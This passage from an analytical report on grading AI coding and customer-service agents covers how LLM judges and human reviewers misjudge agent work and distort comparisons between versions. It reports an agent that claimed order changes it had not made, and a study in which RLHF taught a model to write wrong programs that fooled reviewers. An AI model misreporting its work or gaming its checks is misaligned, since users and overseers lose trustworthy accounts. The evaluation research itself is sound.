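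The raters agreed closely with each other, and two language models imitating a shopper reproduced their ratings well, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. A team that checked its judge only against these human ratings would have concluded that the judge was excellent.

One customer asked how many T-shirt options a shop had, and wanted all pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, small, V-neck and polyester. The agent failed to change one order but reported that it had made the changes, and the customer left happy. Nobody could have detected the error from the messages alone, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. The supervising judge could also see the tool calls, but gave it 7 out of 7.

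The handicapped agents are a more extreme example. Bodhwani and colleagues cut one version off after six steps, so it completed none of its tasks, but its average satisfaction score of 4.64 was the second highest of the 12 versions. Such agents probably widen the gap between satisfaction and success beyond what it would be for agents in normal use. In the main dataset, which has no deliberately broken agents, conversations that satisfied the simulated shopper failed somewhat less often than average.

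Bodhwani and colleagues also looked at mathematics tutoring, where people had rated the tutors and checked the answers. Twelve of 31 conversations rated at least 8 out of 10 ended with a wrong answer. In one, the task was to find how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, which implies 330 in total, but gave the total as 165. The student rated the session 10 out of 10.

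GAUGE's panel was told to judge something other than success and could not see the database, so these results don't show that people are bad at judging success. A human label on a patch is useful only if the reviewer is asked the right question and has the evidence to answer it. A developer who says a patch looks good without running it is in much the same position as the panel.

The supervising judge was considerably better but still far from accurate. It accepted 1,460 conversations, including 292 of the roughly 1,485 failures, a false-acceptance rate of about 20%. It also rejected nearly half of the successes.

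Claude Opus 4.8 still ranked the 25 agents well as a judge, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between its scores and the agents' success rates. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 points, it scored the worse agent higher in fewer than 1% of pairs. When they differed by less, it did so in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31%. Averaging all four judges' scores gave the same 31%, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. Some of these apparent errors may come from imprecision in the measured success rates, most of which have a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the true order of a close pair is often uncertain. But close pairs are also what a team most often has to judge when it compares a new version of an agent with the current one.

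Bodhwani and colleagues also report that Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents. Relative to GPT-5.5's scores, Opus 4.8's scores were 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents on the seven-point scale. This difference doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 was too generous to Claude agents or GPT-5.5 was too harsh on them. Opus 4.8 still gave its three highest average scores to agents based on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, although a Claude Opus 4.6 agent had completed the most tasks.

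## What judge errors do to comparisons between agent versions

A team comparing two versions of an agent can tolerate a good deal of judge error if it affects both versions equally. There is reason to doubt that it does, because judges approve a larger share of the failed patches from stronger agents than from weaker ones. Unequal error rates can change the measured difference between the versions' scores.

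### From error rates to a judged difference

Let *p* be the share of issues that a version solves according to the reference label. The judge approves a share *A* of the successes and a share *F* of the failures, so *F* is the false-acceptance rate. The judged rate *q*, which is the share of all patches the judge approves, is then

*q* = *A* × *p* + *F* × (1 − *p*).

The Youden index *J* is *A* − *F*, so the same equation can take a simpler form:

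*q* = *F* + *J* × *p*.

A version that solved nothing would still score *F*.

Suppose the judge has the same *F* and *J* for both versions. Subtracting one score from the other removes *F* and leaves

*q*(new) − *q*(old) = *J* × [*p*(new) − *p*(old)].

For any judge that does better than guessing, *J* lies between 0 and 1, so the judged difference has the right sign but is too small. If *J* is 0.4, a real improvement of 10 points shows up as 4 points. The main risk is missing an improvement, since a 4-point difference is hard to distinguish from chance on a few hundred tasks.

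Li credits this result to Bross (1954) and Copeland and colleagues (1977), who worked out how misclassified cases distort medical comparisons between groups. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) later warned, in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, that the shrinkage holds only on average, so a single study can still overstate a difference. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which error rates that are only approximately equal fail to shrink the measured difference.

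The overall Youden index can also make a judge look more useful for a comparison than it is. When two versions both solve an issue, or both fail it, a judge that treats the versions alike is equally likely to approve either patch, so on average the issue adds nothing to the judged difference. Only issues that one version solves and the other fails contribute on average. Li found that judges were worse on those tasks. In the web-agent data, the average index was 0.55 on tasks where two agents' outcomes differed and 0.67 on the rest, and the judges of code patches showed the same weakness. Mistaken labels may account for some of this, because a wrong label can make two matching outcomes look different.

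### How unequal error rates invent a gain

In this example, both versions solve 60% of the issues, but the judge's error rates differ between them because the new version's failed patches are more convincing.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Judge approves successes | 90% | 92% |
| Judge approves failures | 50% | 65% |
| Youden index | 0.40 | 0.27 |
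| Judged rate | 74.0% | 81.2% |

The old version's score is 0.90 × 60 + 0.50 × 40 = 74.0, and the new version's is 0.92 × 60 + 0.65 × 40 = 81.2. The judge's scores show a gain of 7.2 points, although the true gain is zero. Extra approvals of failed patches account for 6.0 of those points, and extra approvals of good patches account for the other 1.2. This is consistent with *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, a study of medical screening that attributes most of the bias in comparing two proportions to false-positive rates, especially the difference between them.

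In general, the judged difference is the sum of a shrunken true difference and a term for differential error, meaning error whose rate depends on which version wrote the patch:

*q*(new) − *q*(old) = *J*(old) × [*p*(new) − *p*(old)] + *d*,

where *d* = [*A*(new) − *A*(old)] × *p*(new) + [*F*(new) − *F*(old)] × [1 − *p*(new)].

If the versions are close, the judged difference depends mostly on *d*. If *d* has the opposite sign to the shrunken true difference and is larger in size, the judge picks the wrong version. Suppose the new version in the example had solved only 55% of the issues, 5 points fewer than the old one. Its judged rate would be 79.9%, so the judge would report a gain of 5.9 points. The judge would score the new version above the old one unless it solved 33% of the issues or fewer. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves more generally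 that a bias that depends on the model can reverse a ranking.

Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the usual margin of error accounts only for chance in which tasks the team used. If the judge's verdicts on the two versions were independent, the 7.2-point gain would have a margin of about 7.3 points on 250 tasks, and a careful team would call it inconclusive. On 1,000 tasks the margin would shrink to about 3.6 points, and the team would be confident of an improvement that doesn't exist.

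### Twenty upgrades of real agents

To see how often this happens in practice, Li picked 20 version pairs from the 35 mini-SWE-agent submissions before reading any verdicts. Twelve are model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. The other eight change the reasoning effort, the scaffold, the scaffold and settings together, or the variant of the model. By the tests, nine new versions were clearly better than their predecessors, meaning the 95% interval for the difference lay above zero. The other eleven comparisons were inconclusive.

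All three judges ranked the 35 agents quite well. Li measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of agent pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was between 0.71 and 0.79, so the judges ordered roughly 86% to 90% of the pairs as the tests did. But most of those pairs are agents that differ a lot, like o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, while a release decision usually concerns two agents close together in the ranking.

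Three judges and 20 version pairs make 60 comparisons. For each one, Li subtracted the shrunken true difference from the judged difference and tested whether the remainder differed from zero.

| Judge | Pairs with detectable differential error | Pairs where the judge's decision differed from the tests' | Average error in the judged difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3.3 points |
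| GPT-5 mini | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5.1 points |

Differential error was detectable in 32 of the 60 comparisons (53%). When Li shuffled the verdicts among agents with the same outcome on the same issue, which removes any dependence on the agent, only about 1% of comparisons met the same criterion. The 60 comparisons are far from independent because they share agents and issues, but the gap between 53% and 1% is large enough that the conclusion doesn't depend on their independence. In a typical comparison, the test would reliably detect only a differential error of more than about 8 points, so the 28 comparisons without a detectable effect may well contain smaller errors.

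Most of the errors favoured the new version. The new versions were better by about 6 points on average when scored by the tests, and by about 9 when scored by the judges. Shrinkage alone would have reduced the 6 points to about 2, but differential error added 6.8.

In the tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 25 issues that Claude Opus 4 had failed and failed 16 that Opus 4 had solved, a net gain of 9 issues out of 250. On the issues with complete verdicts, Li puts the gain at 4.0 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +8.9, so the test results don't establish whether Opus 4.5 was better at this kind of task. All three judges' verdicts showed a clear improvement, of 10 to 16 points. Opus 4.5 probably was better, and a team that shipped it based on those verdicts would probably have been right, but it would have believed the gain was two and a half to four times as large as the tests measured.

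In another, more worrying pair, a new scaffold version and a higher effort setting for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the test result by one issue out of 250. Two of the judges, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, scored the new configuration 8.0 and 9.6 points higher, with both intervals well above zero. Since the two configurations did about equally well on the tests, the tendency to favour stronger agents cannot by itself explain the gap. The two judges responded to some other change in the patches, perhaps in their length or style.

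In eight comparisons, a judge's verdict was that the new version had improved, but the test results were not enough to establish an improvement. Five of the eight come from these two pairs. The new version still did slightly better on the tests in six of the eight, all except the two verdicts on Sonnet 4.5.

### The case for trusting the judges' decisions

No judge in Li's study rated a new version of a coding agent clearly worse when the tests showed it was clearly better, or the reverse. The only confident reversal was in customer service, where GPT-6 Sol chose the agent that completed fewer retail tasks.

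The judges' release decisions differed from the tests' in 11 of the 60 comparisons, or 18.3%. These were the eight unsupported improvements and three cases where a judge missed a real improvement. The rate was higher, at 32.7%, in Li's simulations of a judge with equal error rates, mostly because shrinkage made real improvements too small to detect. Separately, the judged difference pointed in the wrong direction in 18.3% of comparisons, often by a small amount, against 21.2% in the simulations.

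The web-agent data show the same thing. Judges and experts reached different decisions in 29 comparisons (32.2%), compared with 50.3% in simulation. In 27 of the 29, the judge merely failed to detect a real difference.

Differential error improved decisions here because judges are more lenient towards stronger agents and most of the new versions were stronger, so the bias restored some of the difference that shrinkage had removed. A team gets this benefit only when its new version is better. The same bias is harmful when the new version is no better but writes more convincing patches, and a team uses the judge because it doesn't know which case it is in. Low disagreement among 20 public releases, most of them upgrades, is therefore weak evidence about the many small changes a team tests internally, some of which make an agent worse.

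The counts also depend on where comparisons happen to fall relative to the significance threshold. When Li excluded empty patches, differing decisions rose from 11 to 13, while comparisons with detectable differential error fell from 32 to 29.

### Close versions are hard to separate even with tests

Many upgrades are too small for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks to confirm, whoever does the grading. Half of Li's version pairs differed by less than 5 points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where the two leading entries each solve 396 of the 500 issues and six more are within 14 issues of them. The paper checked 29 neighbouring pairs, and the tests could not separate any of them.

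Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reached a similar result by a different method. Huang gave each of the 12 code projects equal weight and counted a difference as real only if it was at least 2 points and its interval excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten submissions, 39 did not meet both conditions. When Huang widened the intervals to account for making 45 comparisons at once, all of them included zero.

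*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) states that, in general, the gap between neighbouring agents has to exceed both the error from having a limited set of tasks and the error of the grader. The interval reported with a judge's score usually covers only the first error. A judge's scores can therefore show a clear winner where the tests show none, even though they contain no extra information about which version solves more issues.

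### Correcting the new score with the old version's error rates

If a team knows its judge's error rates, it can try to remove their effect. Turning the equation for the judged rate around gives

*p* = (*q* − *F*) / *J*.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works well if *F* and *J* are measured on the version being scored, which requires reference labels for that version's patches. A team with labels for the old version will be tempted to reuse the old rates, a practice called transported calibration, because it saves labelling patches from every new release.

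In the example above, the correction gives the old version's true rate, (74.0 − 50) / 0.4 = 60%. With the same rates, it gives (81.2 − 50) / 0.4 = 78% for the new version. The new version's true rate is also 60%, so the correction has increased the error in the comparison from 7.2 points to 18, which is 7.2 divided by the old Youden index of 0.4.

When both scores use the same *F* and *J*, the *F* cancels and the corrected difference is the judged difference divided by *J*. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies every difference by 2.5, whether it comes from real progress or from judge error. Transported calibration therefore can never change which version comes out ahead. If the judged scores rank the wrong version higher, the corrected scores do too, by a wider margin.

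Transported calibration does help when the true difference is large and the error rates hardly change. Suppose the new version solves 80% of the issues, a true gain of 20 points, and differential error adds only 2 points to the judged gain. The judged gain is then 0.4 × 20 + 2 = 10 points, which is 10 too low, and the corrected gain is 10 / 0.4 = 25 points, which is 5 too high. However, few release decisions involve a gain of 20 points, and a team would hardly need the correction to detect one.

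Li tried the method on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, transported | Comparisons made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 20 version pairs | 3.8 points | 19.5 points | 59 of 60 |
| AgentRewardBench, pairs of web agents | 4.3 points | 6.7 points | 58% of 180 |
| τ-bench, airline | about 7 points | 28 points | 8 of 8 |
| τ-bench, retail | about 11 points | 46 points | 8 of 8 |

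Some of this damage would occur even if the judge treated every agent alike, because dividing by a small index also magnifies the random error in the measured rates. In Li's simulations of a judge with no differential error, the correction multiplied the average error on the SWE-bench pairs by about 1.7. The observed factor was 5.2, higher than in any of the 200 simulations. On the web data, the correction would have reduced the average error by about 15% without differential error, but it increased the error by 55%. Differential error therefore accounts for much of the damage.

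The correction also failed in more obvious ways. In 35% of the SWE-bench comparisons, it gave a success rate below 0% or above 100%, which Li cut off at the limit. The judges' typical Youden indices on these pairs were only 0.19 to 0.38, so sampling error could bring the estimate down to zero, where the formula is undefined. Li resampled the issues 2,000 times to measure the uncertainty, and in 24.6% of those draws the index for at least one old version was zero or below. Li discarded these draws, so the published interval for the factor of 5.2 reflects only the cases in which the method gives an answer. A team using the method on a similar number of issues would face the same risk. A small positive index is hardly better, because it produces a very large correction that looks legitimate.

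Transported calibration increased error much less for Claude Opus 5.5, the judge that an outage had interrupted, than for the other three judges. On the roughly 87% of patches that all four judges graded, Opus 5.5's average error rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points. The method therefore does not always cause large increases, and it would add less error for a judge with a higher index or with error rates that vary less between versions. Without the correction, Opus 5.5's release decisions differed from the tests' on 6 of the 20 pairs, compared with 5, 3 and 3 for the other judges on the same patches.

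### The same failure on exam questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in a simpler setting, where the correct answers are certain. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on a third of the questions, using only Qwen's answers, and applied those rates to both models on the remaining questions. Qwen stood in for an existing model that has labels, and Gemma for a challenger that has no labels.

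In biology, Gemma was better by 4.8 points, but the judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval from −49.3 to −19.4. This matches the algebra, since −12.7 divided by Qwen's Youden index of 0.38 is about −33. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also got the direction wrong, putting Gemma 11.5 points behind before correction and 21.8 after.

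This reversal had a different cause from the one in Li's data. Mistral Large approved 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, while its false-acceptance rates for the two models were fairly close, at about 60% and 65%. A judge can therefore reverse a comparison by rejecting one model's correct answers more often than the other's, and a team that checked only for false acceptances would have missed the problem.

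Fiedler recommends measuring the Youden index separately for each model and reporting the difference. In biology this check clearly revealed a problem with sharing error rates between models, because the judge's index for Gemma was only 0.09. In mathematics the check missed the problem. The indices were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero, so sharing the rates seemed defensible. The models were practically tied, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When two models are this close, a difference in error rates too small to detect can still decide the result. The check also requires labels for the new model, which sharing the rates was meant to avoid.

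Labelling answers from both models removed the systematic bias but did not always give a usable estimate. When Fiedler applied the same formula in biology with each model's own error rates, the estimated difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ did better. It starts from the success rate among each model's labelled answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine that rate, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. In mathematics it gave −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value. In biology it put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

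An unreliable judge can still get a comparison right. In Fiedler's results for law, Mistral Large put Gemma 2.5 points ahead, almost exactly the true lead of 2.6, because it overestimated both models by nearly the same amount.

These numbers come from small models and exam questions, so they are weak evidence of how large the errors would be on coding-agent patches. The arithmetic still applies, because it is the same for any judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts.

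### When borrowed calibration helps

Huang's results seem to suggest the opposite. Huang used the expert-labelled web runs in AgentRewardBench, graded by a GPT-4o-mini judge and by the benchmarks' own rules. For each of the four agents, Huang fitted a calibration on the other three and used it to predict whether that agent's runs had succeeded. The predictions were better than the raw verdicts in all eight combinations of grader and agent.

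"Better" here means a lower Brier loss, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A calibration can lower this loss without making agents easier to compare. Suppose 70% of the runs a judge approves are successes. Predicting certain success for every approved run gives an average loss of 0.30, because each of the 30% that failed adds a loss of 1. Predicting 70% instead lowers the average loss to 0.21. But every approved run gets the same 70%, whichever agent produced it, so if the judge approves too many of one agent's runs, that agent's average predicted success rate is still too high.

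Huang's method also uses the labels differently from the correction that Li tested. It uses the rate at which approved runs are successes, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula uses the rate at which successes are approved. In the worked example, 73% of the old version's approved patches and 23% of its rejected ones are successes. Applying those two shares to the new version's verdicts gives 0.812 × 73 + 0.188 × 23 ≈ 63.6%. The error is 3.6 points, half that of the raw score and a fifth of the transported correction's.

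This kind of calibration has a drawback: it pulls every agent's estimated score towards that of the agent that supplied the labels. If the judge's error rates were the same for both versions and the new one truly solved 70% of the issues, the method would estimate 62%, so a real gain of 10 points would look like 2. The method shrinks false gains, but it also makes real ones very hard to detect on a benchmark of ordinary size.

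Huang's result comes from four agents attempting the same tasks, and Huang says that new models, scaffolds or kinds of failure would need their own evaluation. The choice of grader also changed which agent ranked first. The experts rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet best, with a success rate about a point above GPT-4o's, while the GPT-4o-mini judge put GPT-4o first.

*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more ambitious approach and tries to model why the judge's errors differ. It estimates where a new chat model would rank by human preference before any person has compared it with another model. The method learns from past comparisons by people and judges how strongly each judge responds to real differences in quality, and how visible features such as length and formatting shift its verdicts. It then adjusts for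 those features in the new model's answers. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, it estimated new models' scores more accurately than the competing methods.

The method assumes that the visible features capture everything that biases the judge, and that the judge responds to them in the same way for the new model. Length and formatting may explain a lot of the bias in judgments of chat answers, but nobody yet knows which features make a strong agent's failed patches convincing. If those patches are convincing because their faults are subtler, no simple feature of the text will reveal this, and the method would count the judge's extra approvals as real progress.

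### Combining several judges

Averaging several judges cancels errors in opposite directions but not the errors they share, and on SWE-bench the judges' errors were mostly shared. Li took a majority vote of the three judges and still found detectable differential error in 11 of the 20 version pairs. The vote's average error was 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 points for a single judge, and on three pairs it led to a different decision than the tests did. Averaging the probabilities the judges gave with their verdicts lowered the average error to 3.0 points, but differential error remained.

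Combining judges worked much better in the customer-service data. Three of the four judges were too generous to the Claude agent and GPT-6 Sol was too harsh on it, so their errors partly cancelled. When Li averaged the judges' probabilities, the errors were about 1 point in both the airline and the retail tasks. Requiring at least three judges to approve gave errors of 2.7 points in the airline tasks and 0.5 points in the retail tasks. Counting a two-to-two tie as an approval exaggerated the retail gap by 8.3 points, although the better agent came out ahead under every rule Li tried.

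The tie rule mattered so much because the judges split two against two on 27% of the conversations, and more often on Claude's than on GPT-4o's. Li could tell which rule worked best only because the correct outcomes were available. Without reference labels, a team cannot tell whether its judges' errors cancel. Agreement among the judges doesn't help, because judges with the same bias also agree. For close pairs, Bodhwani and colleagues found it more dependable to decline to choose when the gap between scores was within its sampling noise, which halved the error rate on the remaining pairs, to 14.8%.

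## What human reviewers find, and how far they agree

A team that can't tell whether its model judges' errors cancel out needs some verdicts from another source, and the obvious source is people who know the code. The most direct evidence on how such people grade agents' patches comes from a March 2026 METR study in which maintainers reviewed patches to their own projects.

### What maintainers accept

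METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects account for 95 of the 500 Verified issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them where any patch came from.

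The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They gave their main reason for each rejection and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards one they would merge. The process differed from ordinary review in two ways. The projects' automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

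The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written patches, although their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent whose patches are accepted on 34% of issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. The agents' adjusted maintainer scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points lower before the adjustment.

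Together, these two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that the maintainers approved their patches on about 23%. The maintainers would therefore have merged about four in ten of the agent patches that passed the tests, compared with about seven in ten of the human ones.

The adjustment rests on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from this small sample. The data are consistent with a re-approval rate of about 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since those were already part of their projects. If that made them more generous, the 68% re-approval rate is too high and the true gap is smaller. Overlooking missing tests favoured the agents and made the gap smaller. None of these problems looks large enough to account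 for the whole gap.

### Why they turned patches down

METR's maintainers could reject a patch for failing to fix the issue, breaking other code, or being poorly written, for instance because it was long-winded or did not follow the project's conventions. Better tests might catch the first two faults, but poorly written code can pass any test.

The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more test-passing patches that did not fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers approved hardly any more of its patches because many of the additional test-passing ones were poorly written. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

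As a result, the agents rank in a different order on the tests than in the maintainers' reviews. The table below uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

| Model | Issues with test-passing patches, of 95 | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
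| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but joint last with the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because Verified tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the exact order should not be taken seriously. Still, if the standard is what a maintainer would merge, the tests' error can differ between models, as judges' error does.

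It is unclear whether the tests overrate newer agents more than older ones. The maintainers' adjusted scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. METR found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. Li's judges approved a far larger share of failed patches, so most of those approvals were probably mistakes. The sample is small, though, and METR did not draw it at random. Maintainers who reject many test-passing patches over quality would also reject some working patches that had failed the tests.

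The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and maintainers may judge newer agents' patches more favorably. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The agents tested had only one attempt at each patch and could not revise it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller comparison on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR's own staff picked one agent run per task at random and checked whether a project could merge the result without substantial extra work. The early-2025 agent often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it stood, because of missing tests, formatting problems or general quality. The reviewers weren't maintainers and knew that an agent had written the code, so the later study is better evidence.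 But both studies found that passing the tests is quite different from being ready to merge, and the earlier one shows that this isn't limited to very short fixes.

### The argument for independent review

METR's results show that maintainers apply a different standard from the tests. The argument that teams need independent human review rests on three claims: tests miss some faults, judges that read patches approve a larger share of failed patches when the agent is stronger, and a second model checking the first may make the same mistakes. If all three are true, a team needs at least some labels from a source whose errors don't depend on the agent or the judge.

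The claim about tests has the most support. Wang and colleagues found wrong patches among those that passed, SWE-ABS found more, and OpenAI's engineers found faulty tests in both benchmarks they audited. Better tests catch more faults in behaviour and cost less to run than human review, but they can't fully replace it, because people still have to check the tests against the issue and no test can establish whether a team's maintainers would find the code acceptable.

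The claim about stronger agents rests mainly on Li's two sets of coding agents, whose labels come from tests. This is awkward for the argument, which depends on the tests to show that judges err but also on the claim that the tests are unreliable. Li checked with GPT-5.5 and found no sign that bad tests caused the trend, but that check used another model. Human labels are needed partly to find out whether the claim about stronger agents is true.

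It may also not apply to judges with better evidence. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied when a weaker model can review a stronger agent's work. They found that structured evidence nobody had checked led reviewers of GPT-5.4's runs to catch more faults but also to reject more good patches. On 122 further runs, evidence from the official tests helped five of six reviewers catch more faults and reject fewer good patches, and two classified every run correctly. Larger reviewer models were not consistently better.

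That limits the pessimistic view of judges, but people are still needed. The labels in the study also came from running the code, so reviewers who saw the official test results had something close to the answer, including any mistakes in those tests. A team working on a new issue has no official tests. For that case, Guo and colleagues tried automatic checks first, including generated tests that failed before the patch, and left the unresolved cases to the reviewer. Most of the wrong rejections came from those cases.

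Majority votes in Li's study removed little of the judges' error on code, which is one piece of evidence that judges make the same mistakes. *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, shows how such mistakes can escape even when a person is involved. GPT-5.6-Luna rated each of 353 patches twice, in separate calls, on a scale from 0 to 100. To save work, an expert reviewed only the 41 patches whose ratings differed by more than 20 points, and judged 29 of them incomplete. Of the 100 patches that had passed the tests, the expert judged 8 incomplete. That is a minimum, because the expert would not have seen a patch whose fault both calls missed.

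If the three claims hold, a team's labels don't have to be perfect. As with a judge, mistakes that are equally common for both versions make a real difference look smaller but don't favour either version.

The labels have to be fresh. Some teams regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled patches to see whether the judge has changed. Li points out that this set contains no patches from the new version of the agent, so it can't reveal errors the judge makes on those patches.

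### Disagreement, taste and cost

Maintainers re-approved 68% of the patches their own projects had merged. A critic of human review would cite this first, because it makes maintainers' verdicts look about as noisy as a language-model judge's.

Much of the disagreement is about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to something they would merge, and they rated around 85% of those patches at least 80% of the way there. METR also recalculated the agents' scores with 80% progress as the pass mark, and they were still roughly half the test scores, so strictness about details doesn't account for the main result.

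Each patch had only one reviewer, so the study could not measure how often two maintainers would agree on the same patch. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided their patches between them at random. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewing maintainer each, so the pytest figure could reflect strict project standards or a strict reviewer.

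Reviewers' taste is a problem only if the label mixes it with correctness. METR could partly separate the two because it asked maintainers to give a reason for every rejection. Asking about behaviour and quality separately would separate them better, because a patch can fail on both and the maintainers named only the main reason.

Human review takes too long to apply to every patch from every release. Reviewing 489 patches twice each, at ten minutes a review, would take 163 hours of skilled work, and ten minutes is short for a change to an unfamiliar part of a large project. But reviewers don't need to label every patch, because labels on a random sample of tasks are enough to estimate how two versions differ.

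### Reviewers who approve wrong programs

A more serious objection is that people's errors may also depend on the agent. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, usually with an automatic score that approximates their approval.

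Wen and colleagues trained a small, 7-billion-parameter coding model on contest problems. In a pilot, reviewers had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded the model when its program passed a problem's two simplest tests. Ten engineering and computer science students then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training, on 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. They were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had written each program.

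The students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although the share of correct programs hardly changed. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students' false-acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. A team using this panel to compare the two versions would have found a large improvement that was mostly not real, the same mistake Li found in judges.

The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But wrong programs from after the training could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas those from before it typically failed the first one. The code had also become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the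 benchmark's tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet only the earlier model's program failed the students' tests.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the misleading behavior came more from the training reward than from any general gain in ability. The danger is probably greatest when an agent has trained against checks like the ones its reviewers use. A team that trains its agent on a judge's scores has particular reason to be wary of reviewers who, like the judge, read the patch and decide whether it looks right.

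The experiment is weak evidence about how often a current agent would mislead experienced maintainers. It used students, short programs, a strict time limit and a reward designed to resemble the students' own checks. With only ten students, the increase in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049). It does show that human review can have differential error even when the reviewers are blinded and can run the code.

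In Wen and colleagues' data, the students' verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with the correct answers (0.49). People who check programs in the same way miss the same faults, so agreement between two reviewers does not guarantee a correct label, and neither does agreement between two model judges.

Complexity may be another source of error. In a later study, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 developers decide whether to accept a suggested revision to a piece of code. They varied how complex the code was and whether it was labeled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If a new version of an agent writes more complicated patches than the old one, human reviewers too may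 miss its failures more often.

Developers say they review AI-written changes more strictly than human-written ones. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review both kinds of change. About 65% said they start with less trust in AI-written changes. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would withhold approval from an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These are self-reports, and the experiment with 385 developers suggests that people may be less strict in practice than they believe.

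### What independence requires in practice

These results mean that human labels are useful for checking a judge only if the review process keeps reviewers' errors independent of both the agent and the judge, and hiring people does not by itself ensure that.

Reviewers should not know which agent or version wrote a patch, whether it passed the tests, or what any judge said about it. In published reviews, the reviewers often had some of this information. METR's maintainers knew that the patches had passed a grader, and the expert in *SecProbe* saw the test evidence and both of the model's explanations. Either kind of information can bias a reviewer towards the verdict that the review is supposed to check.

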